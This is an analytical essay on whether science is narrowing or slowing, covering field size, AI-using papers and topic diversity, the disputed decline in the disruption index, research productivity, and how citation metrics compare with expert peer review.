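Fields usually grow as they age, so the changes could be due to age rather than size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the two by comparing each subject with itself in other years while allowing for a general trend over time. In this analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

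If the model is right, field size has a real effect, but it is much smaller than the gap between the headline figures. Going from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000 is two tenfold increases, which would raise the correlation by about 0.18. The difference between 0.25 and 0.74 is 0.49. Field size therefore seems to account for a little over a third of the gap, and the rest comes from time and from lasting differences between subjects.

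Chu and Evans also checked whether individual authors changed their habits or a new generation cited differently. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1% and about two points less likely to go to papers in the bottom half. The size of the field when authors first published made much less difference than its size when they wrote the citing paper. This fits the overload mechanism, because even experienced researchers seem to fall back on famous papers when there is too much to read.

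Chu and Evans could not directly rule out that causation runs the other way, with a field becoming large because it had settled on a few important papers. A new field may try several approaches until it finds a very productive one, and this success may then attract more researchers. Chu and Evans doubt, however, that one early set of papers could be enough to guide a field for decades.

Researchers who cite the same papers may also be studying different topics. A thousand biologists can cite one technique for measuring protein while each studies a different protein. Chu and Evans have good evidence that attention is more concentrated in large fields, but measuring how far the range of questions has shrunk would require data on what the papers are about.

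### Papers that use AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues measured what papers are about. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, they identified 310,957, or 0.75%, as using AI. Most of this AI was conventional machine learning, such as programs that classify images, since chatbots arrived only at the end of the period.

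Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. If AI caused these differences, researchers would have a strong reason to choose projects that suit it.

But people who publish a lot are also more likely to have used AI at least once. Suppose nine scientists in ten write one paper a year and the tenth writes 11, and that each paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, which has no effect on anyone's output. Scientists with at least one AI paper that year will average about 6.4 papers, and the others about 1.9, so the AI users will seem 3.3 times as productive. Kusumegi and colleagues' first analysis of chatbots and output had a similar problem. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar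 early careers. That helps, but careers that begin alike can still diverge for other reasons, and Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

To measure the range of topics, they used knowledge extent, the greatest distance of any paper in a sample from the sample's centre. Another language model turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a space where similar papers lie close together. If **p**ᵢ is the position of paper i and there are n papers, the centre is

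**c** = (1/n) Σ **p**ᵢ

and the knowledge extent is

KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

In each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, calculated the knowledge extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Their knowledge extent was smaller in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields.

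Knowledge extent depends on the single paper farthest from the centre, so it can be a poor guide to where the others are. If 999 papers are at 0 on a line and one is at 10, the centre is at 0.01 and the knowledge extent is 9.99. If 500 are at −9 and 500 are at 9, the centre is at 0 and the knowledge extent is 9. The field with one outlier therefore scores higher than the field with two equally large schools of thought. Repeating the draw 1,000 times makes the result less dependent on which papers happened to be in one sample, but it still depends on the most unusual paper in each sample.

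It is also hard to translate 4.63% into a number of topics, because knowledge extent is a distance, like the radius of a circle. Reducing a circle's radius by 4.63% reduces its area by about 9%, and in a space with 768 dimensions the same reduction in radius would remove almost all of the volume. We can't tell from any of these percentages how many questions scientists have stopped asking.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers had lower Shannon entropy, the measure of variety and balance. Entropy doesn't depend on one unusual paper, so it is better evidence that AI papers are more concentrated. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from over 227 million works in 46 fields. It separated papers that used AI as a method from papers that only mentioned it, and found that research using AI was concentrated in a few topics.

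### From AI papers to science as a whole

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science after AI with science before it, so their comparison doesn't establish their claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Papers that share a method will often cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. Physics papers that use telescopes presumably cover a narrower range than other physics papers, but that wouldn't show that telescopes narrowed physics.

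AI papers were also a very small part of the sample. If a field has 100 equally popular topics and 0.75% of its papers move from their usual topics to one of them, the effective number of topics falls from 100 to 99.8. So even if every AI paper had been on the same topic, science would have been almost as diverse. If AI papers made up 20% of the field and all moved to one topic, the effective number would fall to 63. The share of papers using AI has been rising quickly, so the concern is more reasonable as a forecast than as a description of the period that Hao and colleagues studied.

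Their results on later citations can also be interpreted in more than one way. Papers that cite an AI paper spread out 3.46% further from it than papers citing other work do, but they cite each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues describe this as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, with more duplicated work. But researchers in unrelated areas may be borrowing the same AI method and have no reason to cite each other. This would explain both the wider spread and the fewer citations between papers, even if nobody had moved to a more popular topic.

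Individual AI papers can also be more original than average. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored over a million papers for creativity, defined as novelty combined with citation impact. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. When researchers used existing AI tools, the novelty came mainly from combining known ideas in new ways and less from introducing new concepts.

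This can be true even when research is concentrated on one kind of problem. The first geologist to classify rocks with a neural network has made a new combination, and so has the first to classify fossils with one. If hundreds of others do something similar, each paper may be fairly original even though the papers cluster around one kind of problem. Measuring each paper's novelty would not reveal this clustering, because diversity depends on how much the papers differ from one another.

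Hao and colleagues examined why AI spread to some topics more than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference, but the amount of available data seemed to matter. This is plausible because most machine learning programs need many examples to learn from, and it suggests that questions with little data, such as some questions about origins, could be neglected.

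An AI tool that supplies missing data could therefore have the opposite effect. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one.

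For example, if a field had been publishing 80 papers a year on proteins with known structures and 20 on the rest, and the 80 stayed the same, the 20 would rise to between 23 and 28. The less-studied proteins' share of papers would rise from 20% to between 22% and 26%, a moderate shift towards diversity. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had moved in the same direction, and the rate at which biologists solved structures by experiment hardly changed.

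Their design shows a tool's effects better than Hao and colleagues' does, because they could compare the same kinds of research before and after AlphaFold2's sudden release. But AlphaFold2 is only one tool, and an unusual one. Together, the two studies suggest that AI draws researchers to the topics it makes easier to study. With many tools, those will be topics that already have a lot of data, but AlphaFold2 made neglected proteins easier to study.

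### Topics after 2022

If chatbots had made science much narrower, we might expect papers to have become more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They picked random pairs of papers from each year and measured how much the scientific terms in each pair overlapped.

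For each pair, let P and Q be the two papers' shares of each term, and let M be the average of P and Q. Using Shannon entropy with logarithms to base 2, the distance between the papers is

d = √(H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2)

The distance is 0 if the two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. If each paper uses two terms equally often and one term appears in both, H(M) is 1.5 and H(P) and H(Q) are both 1, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Bekkerman and colleagues define a field's topic diversity as the average distance between pairs of papers.

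At first, the health and life sciences seemed to have become sharply less diverse after 2022. Much of this turned out to come from standard phrases about licences, data and authors' contributions, which journals were asking for more often. Once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these phrases, most of the decline disappeared. The remaining trends, in thousandths of a unit per year, were:

| Discipline | Before 2023 | After 2022 |
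|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Computer science had the clearest decline, but it began well before 2022 and has since slowed slightly. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field converging on areas such as deep learning. Physics and mathematics changed very little.

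The health and life sciences still seem to be losing diversity faster than before, though the change did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that the rest of the decline comes from standard phrases they failed to remove. This is plausible, but with only three years of data after 2022 they could easily miss a real change. The range of uncertainty for the health sciences includes a decline about as fast as the recent one in computer science. When the researchers measured overlap between all the words in the papers, including standard phrases, the decline in both the health and the life sciences became more than four times as fast, but nobody can tell from that measure alone how much of the change was in the topics.

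The average distance between random papers is also a poor way to detect crowding within a small group. If 0.75% of a field's papers use AI, only about one random pair in 18,000 consists of two AI papers. Bekkerman and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs a year for their analysis of scientific terms, so each year's sample would contain about six such pairs. AI papers could therefore be as concentrated as Hao and colleagues found while barely changing the average for the whole field. The two results don't contradict each other, but Bekkerman and colleagues' is more relevant to whether science as a whole has narrowed.

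Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found signs that research was broadening. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, an increase well above the earlier trend. These scientists don't seem to have all moved into the same few areas, since papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread over more than 3,000 topics.

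Zheng and colleagues sorted authors by how much their recent writing resembled the output of large language models. Those with the strongest signs of AI writing were already exploring more fields than other authors before 2023, so chatbots can't explain the whole difference. Scientists who explore more fields may have been more likely to adopt AI. The gap widened after 2022, even when Zheng and colleagues allowed for differences in the number of papers, but they stress that they can't say whether AI caused the widening.

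### How much of the narrowing comes from counting

None of these studies compares the topics chosen by researchers whose jobs depend on paper counts with the topics chosen by similar researchers whose jobs don't. Any estimate of how much counting papers has narrowed science must therefore be rough.

The extra papers that rewards for output produce probably add little to the entrenchment that a growing and ageing field would have had anyway. Suppose these rewards had doubled the output of every field, which is a generous assumption because much of the growth in papers comes from countries with more and more scientists. In Chu and Evans's model, a tenfold increase in output raises the rank correlation of the top papers by 0.09, so doubling raises it by 0.09 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.03.

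Researchers could have reason to use AI even if nobody counted papers. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI users had an even larger advantage in citations than in papers. If AI caused the whole advantage, a university that switched from counting papers to counting citations would give its researchers more reason to use AI. Other rewards for visible results would also encourage its use, as long as AI helps to produce them.

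The case against paper counts is strongest for individual researchers' choice of projects, since the evidence from tenure and HHMI suggests that researchers explore more when they have less need to show quick results. Counting papers probably leads some researchers to choose safer projects, especially before a tenure or grant decision. But Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests that some of this caution would remain even with a perfect measure of each result's value. Many researchers who are cautious for a few years may also take more risks later, which would limit the effect on the field as a whole.

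It also isn't clear that research has narrowed much overall. Of the five disciplines that Bekkerman and colleagues studied, only computer science had a large and lasting decline in topic diversity. The success of deep learning is a simpler explanation for that decline than the way universities count papers.

China's 2020 decision to stop cash payments for individual papers could provide a better test. Some Chinese universities had paid far more than others, so researchers could compare how the effective number of topics changed at each. If the payments had been narrowing research, diversity should have risen most at the universities that had paid the most. The pandemic would distort this comparison only if it affected those universities differently from the rest.

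## Measuring disruption instead of output

The disruption index, or CD index, is the best-known attempt to improve on counting papers. It uses later citations to estimate whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. Funk and Owen-Smith designed it for patents in 2017, and other researchers soon applied it to papers.

To score a paper, sort later papers into three groups:

- Nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
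- Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If the three groups contain 60, 20 and 20 papers, D is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The maximum is 1, when later papers cite the paper but none cite its references. The minimum is −1, when every later paper that cites either the paper or its references cites both. The idea is that if later researchers stop citing the work a paper built on, the paper has probably made that earlier work unnecessary.

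### The reported decline

Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) calculated the index for 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents, using citations from the first five years. *Nature* published a version of their preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, in 2023. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 because it replaced rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, on calculating how electrons behave in materials, scored −0.22 because it made the theorems it used more valuable. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes.

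The average score fell sharply in every field. Between 1945 and 2010 it went from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for drug and medicine patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03. The verbs used in titles also changed, from words such as "produce" and "determine" to words such as "improve" and "enhance".

However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. If a field publishes 10 highly disruptive papers among 100 one year and 10 among 1,000 decades later, their share falls from 10% to 1%, but the field still produces as many of them as before. So even if the decline is real, it shows that the typical paper has become less disruptive, not that science produces fewer highly disruptive papers each year.

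### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, because they count papers that cite its references. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records explain most of the decline.

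The average disruption score could fall even if science had not changed. Suppose every paper with recorded references scores 0 and every paper without them scores 1. If better databases reduce the share of papers without recorded references from 30% to 2%, the average score falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of two graphs, although the main analysis included them. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. The team then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

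Dropping every paper with a score of 1 can bias the test, because it also removes any paper whose score is accurate. But Holst and colleagues got a similar result in SciSciNet, a free database, when they dropped only papers that had both a score of 1 and no references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the problem was SciSciNet. About a fifth of the records they could match to another database were not research. They included millions of editorials and obituaries, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books. Such works have no references to list. Their share of the sample fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, enough to create a false decline in disruptiveness by itself. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study, and it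 listed references for 45 of them. The original study had excluded the other three.

Park and colleagues also applied Holst's statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, to the original data. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a statistically significant decline.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The remaining decline of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the fall that the original paper reported for the physical sciences, and about a sixth of the fall for the social sciences. Park and colleagues call it large because it nearly equals the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But if Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above average on a scale from −1 to 1, the index may not be very good at recognising important work.

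*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then Holst's title claimed only that these artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to a statement from the team's university, VUB (2026). Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says in the statement that the result does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument because the Web of Science is not open. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says his team reconstructed the original analysis, and Funk says they did it improperly. The Trump administration cited the reported decline in a plan to restructure American research funding, according to Curry and Waltman's *Disruption eruption* (2026).

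### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, the index could fall because papers now cite more. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. To see the effect, rewrite the index as

D = d / (1 + R)

where d = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ) and R = Nₖ/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ). In the example with 60, 20 and 20 papers, d is 0.5 and R is 0.25, which gives 0.4 as before. Now suppose the paper has a longer reference list, so that 120 later papers cite something on it without citing the paper itself. R rises to 1.5 and D falls to 0.2, although everyone who uses the paper treats it exactly as before. Petersen and colleagues argue that R grows in proportion to the length of reference lists, which pushes scores towards zero.

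When they allowed for this in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, disruption rose slightly after 2005. But the changes over the whole period were tiny, and most of the decline that Park and colleagues reported happened before 1995. The study is therefore better evidence that the index is biased than that the earlier decline was false.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, reply that the number of references matters much less than how famous the most-cited one is. Citations are so unequal that the top reference typically receives about 40% of all the citations to a paper's references. They therefore replace R with b, the number of citations to the top reference divided by the number to the paper itself:

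D ≈ d / (1 + b)

This leaves out a factor of about 2.5, so it is only a rough guide. If d is 0.5 and the paper is cited as often as its top reference, D is about 0.25. If the top reference instead has 100 times as many citations as the paper, D is about 0.005. The median b in their data is 119, which is why most papers score close to zero.

Lin and colleagues show that the length of the reference list makes no difference to D once d and b are held fixed. This doesn't answer Petersen, because in Lin and colleagues' own formula d and b determine D almost completely. A longer list could still affect D through b, since an author who lists 51 references instead of 7 has more chances to include a very famous paper, which would raise b.

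### How much 105 studies add

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with information on the trend, and most report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its five authors, so they were judging a literature in which their own reputation was at stake, though that doesn't make the inventory wrong. They also added comments to some entries, such as one saying that the rules Petersen's team used to exclude papers may have biased its analysis against finding disruptive work.

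The studies are also less independent than one might assume from the total. The team found most of them among 1,587 works that cite one of four papers on the disruption index, and 20 of the studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. If longer reference lists bias the index, they bias it in all of these studies. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the evidence as more than 100 independent studies, but the inventory includes Park and colleagues' reply to Holst.

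Studies that don't use citations are more valuable here, because missing references can't affect them. The inventory has several, and they also report declines. One analyses the wording of American patents, and others cover car models, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and a style of Brazilian music. The patent study is relevant to technology, but the study of woodblock prints seems to have little bearing on physics. There are exceptions to the decline, including fetal surgery and, after 2014, research on AI. Wu and colleagues point out that a purely mechanical error would not be expected to produce such a pattern. This is a reasonable argument that the index measures more than errors, but it doesn't show how much of the overall decline is real.

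### What a high score means

Lin and colleagues think the index measures displacement, or whether researchers cite a paper in place of its most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's paper displaced its most-cited reference, Pauling and Robert Corey's competing model of DNA. On this interpretation, a low score doesn't mean that a paper was unimportant. The 2001 paper on the human genome scored −0.017, in the bottom 6%. A 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, scored −0.58, though one of its authors shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The paper confirmed a theory, so later researchers cited the two together.

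Both papers were clear cases of progress by most philosophers' standards. A measure of displacement can also miss branching progress, in which a new theory improves on an old one without replacing its rivals.

A high score doesn't guarantee importance either. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give the example of a paper with only three later papers counted in its score. If two cite it without its references and one cites it with them, it scores 0.33. They also re-examined data from a study that had linked disruption to younger scientists. Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Researchers in Iraq and Nigeria may be replacing internationally known references with local ones. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) reports that a team led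 by Jens Newig found high scores in the social sciences often reflect relabelled ideas and missing citations.

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the index on 10.7 million papers. They asked how often a randomly chosen honoured paper would score higher than a randomly chosen other paper. A coin toss would get this right half the time. These are the results for the original index and for a simple count of citations:

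| Honoured papers | Disruption index | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 53% | 99.9% |
| Turing Award (computing) | 63% | 83% |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 31% | 97% |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 25% | 99% |

Three of the other versions did much better than the original, but none beat citations. Adding any of the eight to the citation count made little or no difference, except in the case of the Turing Award. The test is somewhat biased against the index, since prizes also go to work that confirms earlier theories, and prizes may attract citations.

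In an earlier survey that Lin and colleagues reanalysed, 20 scientists named papers that had either disrupted their field or developed existing ideas. The index separated the two kinds correctly 83% of the time, though the survey was small and had given the scientists examples of each kind. The index may be able to help historians distinguish between two kinds of well-known paper, but it is still poor at finding the important papers among millions of others, so it is not much help to a hiring committee.

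### Counting new phrases

Another approach is to look at what papers are about. Park and colleagues divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words, and found that this ratio had fallen by more than three-quarters since 1945. But the ratio tends to fall as titles are added, because common words repeat. If four times as much text contains only twice as many different words, the ratio halves even though the vocabulary has grown.

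Staša Milojević avoided this problem in *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015) by counting the different phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. Suppose 1,000 physics titles from 1960 contain 3,000 different phrases, and 1,000 from 2010 also contain 3,000. By this measure, physics covered no wider a range of ideas in 2010 than in 1960, even if physicists published many more papers. Milojević applied the method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, and found that the range of ideas did not necessarily grow when the number of papers did.

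The measure counts every phrase equally, so a new name for an old idea adds as much as the first mention of quarks. It also can't show that scientists have answered a question. If physicists explained ten puzzling phenomena with one theory, they might need fewer phrases afterwards, and the measure would go down because they had succeeded.

### Research effort per improvement

Economists have tried to measure how much improvement each researcher produces. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

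research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom et al. found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine too.

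This result depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, research productivity rose. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number added per year by about 3 million. With 18 times as many researchers, the number added per researcher still increased more than 100,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues have a good reason for using growth rates, which are the right scale for testing the economist Paul Romer's model of growth. The model predicts that twice as many researchers should make the economy grow twice as fast. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, says that data from post-war America completely contradict this prediction, since research expanded while productivity growth fell. Growth rates also matter for living standards, but they are less suitable for measuring scientific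 progress in general, because nobody knows what it would mean for biologists to double their understanding of the cell.

### The production-progress paradox

In July 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan brought such evidence together in an essay, *Could AI slow science?* They wrote that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They called this the production-progress paradox.

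Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that AI would probably widen the gap. They said AI companies and funders are trying to speed up the production of papers, although production is not what holds science back. They compared this to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Researchers who use AI without understanding it can also spread errors, and a program that predicts well may let a field keep a bad theory for longer. They did not consider this outcome inevitable.

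The claim about papers is secure, whatever the exact multiple, but the claim about progress depends on measures that mostly have serious problems. Several of these measures agree, but if each is unreliable for its own reasons, their agreement is only modest evidence.

The measures also don't all show a slowdown. When the numbers of papers and researchers are growing, a steady number of highly disruptive papers, or steady growth in transistors, means that progress per year has not fallen, although progress per paper or per researcher has, which is still a concern for research funders.

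Even a real gap wouldn't show that excessive publishing had caused it. Chu and Evans's work on large fields suggests excessive publishing could have contributed, since new ideas get less attention when there is too much to read. But many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. If each breakthrough took 500 times as much work in 2015 as in 1900, a 500-fold increase in papers would have kept progress steady, and progress would have almost stopped without the extra work. In that case, a government that responded to the paradox by cutting research would slow progress.

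### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Since then, AI has helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

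The proof shows that AI can do more than increase the number of papers. It is progress by nearly any definition. A paper count would record it as one paper, but its consequences are much larger, because mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming that the hypothesis, or a more general version of it, was true. The proof covers the general version for a family of related functions, which is enough to guarantee that a fast 1976 test for prime numbers always works.

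The proof doesn't show how fast science is progressing. If results of this size arrive at random and there is one in a year, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every forty years to more than five a year. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a proof, which largely removes the bottleneck that worries Kapoor and Narayanan. A biologist with an AI-generated hypothesis still has to do the experiment. The proof therefore counts against the idea that AI only increases production, but it is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that progress depends on bottlenecks elsewhere.

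According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the original proof ran to 17 million lines, but a version posted five days later had 76,000. The proof was progress on Bird's account as soon as people knew the hypothesis was true, while on Dellsén's the amount of progress depends on how much the published proof enables them to understand.

We can't yet use the disruption index to judge recent papers, because it needs years of citations. Lin and colleagues say a paper's score may take ten years or more to settle.

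### If careers depended on disruption

Lin and colleagues want to make the index a practical tool for evaluating research, and have published scores for 49 million articles. If universities used those scores to hire people, the four mechanisms that can spoil a paper count would apply to the scores too, and authors could cheat very easily because they choose their own references.

An author could raise a paper's score by leaving out references, even though the research and its readers would stay the same. In the example with groups of 60, 20 and 20, suppose the most famous reference is the only one of the paper's references cited by 15 of the 20 papers that cite both the paper and its references, and by 15 of the 20 that don't cite the paper. If the author left that reference out, the first 15 would count as citing the paper alone, and the other 15 would no longer count. The groups would become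 75, 5 and 5, and the score would rise from 0.4 to 70/85, or 0.82. Leaving out every reference would raise it to 1.

Evaluators could refuse to score papers without references, as many researchers already do, but *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that papers with very few references also tend to get inflated scores. Referees would probably insist that authors cite the famous paper if the omission were obvious, but they would be less likely to notice when an author cites an obscure paper instead of a well-known one that made the same point. In *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026), the creator of a different citation score expects researchers to respond to it similarly, by not citing relevant work by their co-authors.

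The disruption index is harder to manipulate in some ways than a paper count, because authors can't control whom later researchers cite and have to wait years for the result. But it would probably fail faster as a target, since deleting a reference takes no work, unlike splitting a study into three papers. Deleting references would also do more damage, because readers use them to find earlier work and to check what a claim is based on.

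A score based on the text would avoid this trick. OpenAlex, an open database of research, is considering such a score for novelty (Demes, 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*). The score grew out of a competition that judged entries against the ratings of experts who had read the papers in full. But the researchers who wrote those papers did not know that a program would score them. Researchers who expect to be scored this way could describe ordinary work in unusual terms.

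Honest researchers would also have a reason to avoid useful work. Suppose a team repeats an important experiment. Later, 30 papers cite the replication, and 25 of those also cite the original. Another 200 cite only the original. The replication scores (5 − 25)/230, or about −0.09, so a researcher who needed a high average score would do better not to publish it.

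## Judging research without relying on counts

If authors can raise even a disruption score by deleting references, universities may prefer to have experts read the research. Defenders of metrics reply that experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so replacing a count with a panel may only exchange one set of errors for another.

### The case for metrics

Britain spent an estimated £246 million on its 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels rated universities' research. Traag and Waltman (2018) report in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* that panel members' time accounted for only £19 million of this, while universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions. In 2017–18 England's funding council distributed £685 million based on the ratings for publications. If it distributed the same amount each year for six years, the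 exercise cost at most about 6% of the money allocated using its results. That may be acceptable, but using a citation database would cost far less.

Experts also disagree with each other. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 successful grant applications, 59% of which would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. In another study, of 6,873 grants from an American heart and lung institute, the reviewers' rankings were hardly better than chance at predicting which grants would lead to a very highly cited paper. This is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the study left out the applications they had rejected and so couldn't measure how well they spotted weak ones.

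A reviewer who favours a friend or a familiar method can call this a judgement of quality, and the losing applicant can hardly prove otherwise, whereas anyone can check whether an applicant met a published threshold. Even fair panels can narrow the range of research. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a proposal on AI news systems in a language with few speakers and no dataset with one on a popular English-language system. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

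### When citations agree with reviewers

*The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), a review commissioned by a British government minister to examine whether metrics could replace expert panels, concluded that metrics "should support, not supplant, expert judgement". Part of its evidence was a comparison of metrics with REF reviewers' ratings of individual publications. The ratings' correlations with citations were only about 0.2 to 0.4.

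Traag and Waltman objected that this was the wrong comparison because the REF exists to assess institutions. For each university and field, they compared the share of papers that reviewers had given the top rating, four stars, with the share that were among the most-cited 10% in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and also above 0.8 in economics, chemistry, clinical medicine and public health. About 30% of all papers got four stars, and switching from reviewers to citations would typically have changed a physics department's share by almost three percentage points. Two panels of reviewers might have disagreed nearly as much, though Traag and Waltman had to simulate the second panel because nobody had run one.

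They compared shares because department size alone can make totals agree. A large department has more four-star papers and more highly cited papers than a small one, even if citations are unrelated to quality. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 between totals but only 0.39 between shares.

Agreement is better for institutions because errors partly cancel. Suppose a citation-based score is typically off by 10 points for a single paper, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. For the average of 100 papers, the typical error is 10/√100, or 1 point. For a researcher with four papers, it is 5 points. Citations are therefore less reliable for choosing between two job candidates than for comparing departments. Even a perfectly accurate score for a department wouldn't show which of its members had done the good work.

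Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out. The database Traag and Waltman used covered over 90% of submitted publications in the natural sciences but only 10–30% in the arts and humanities, and counting more historians at a university doesn't make up for the books the database leaves out. Even in physics, using citations would have changed some institutions' results greatly, giving Oxford 22% fewer four-star papers and Aberystwyth 255% more.

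Italian data give defenders of metrics a stronger argument, because they allow citations to be compared with a second reviewer. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, studied 4,560 papers that two reviewers had each scored from 3 to 30. For single papers, predictions from citations typically differed from the first reviewer's score by about 3 points, and so did the second reviewer's score. This makes it fair to ask what an expert adds to a citation count when judging a single paper.

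But a small error doesn't require much insight. Italian researchers had submitted what they considered their best work, so the scores may have been close together. If every score had been between 20 and 26, someone who guessed 23 for every paper without reading any would never have been wrong by more than 3. The low correlations that *The Metric Tide* found for single papers are a better warning about judging individuals.

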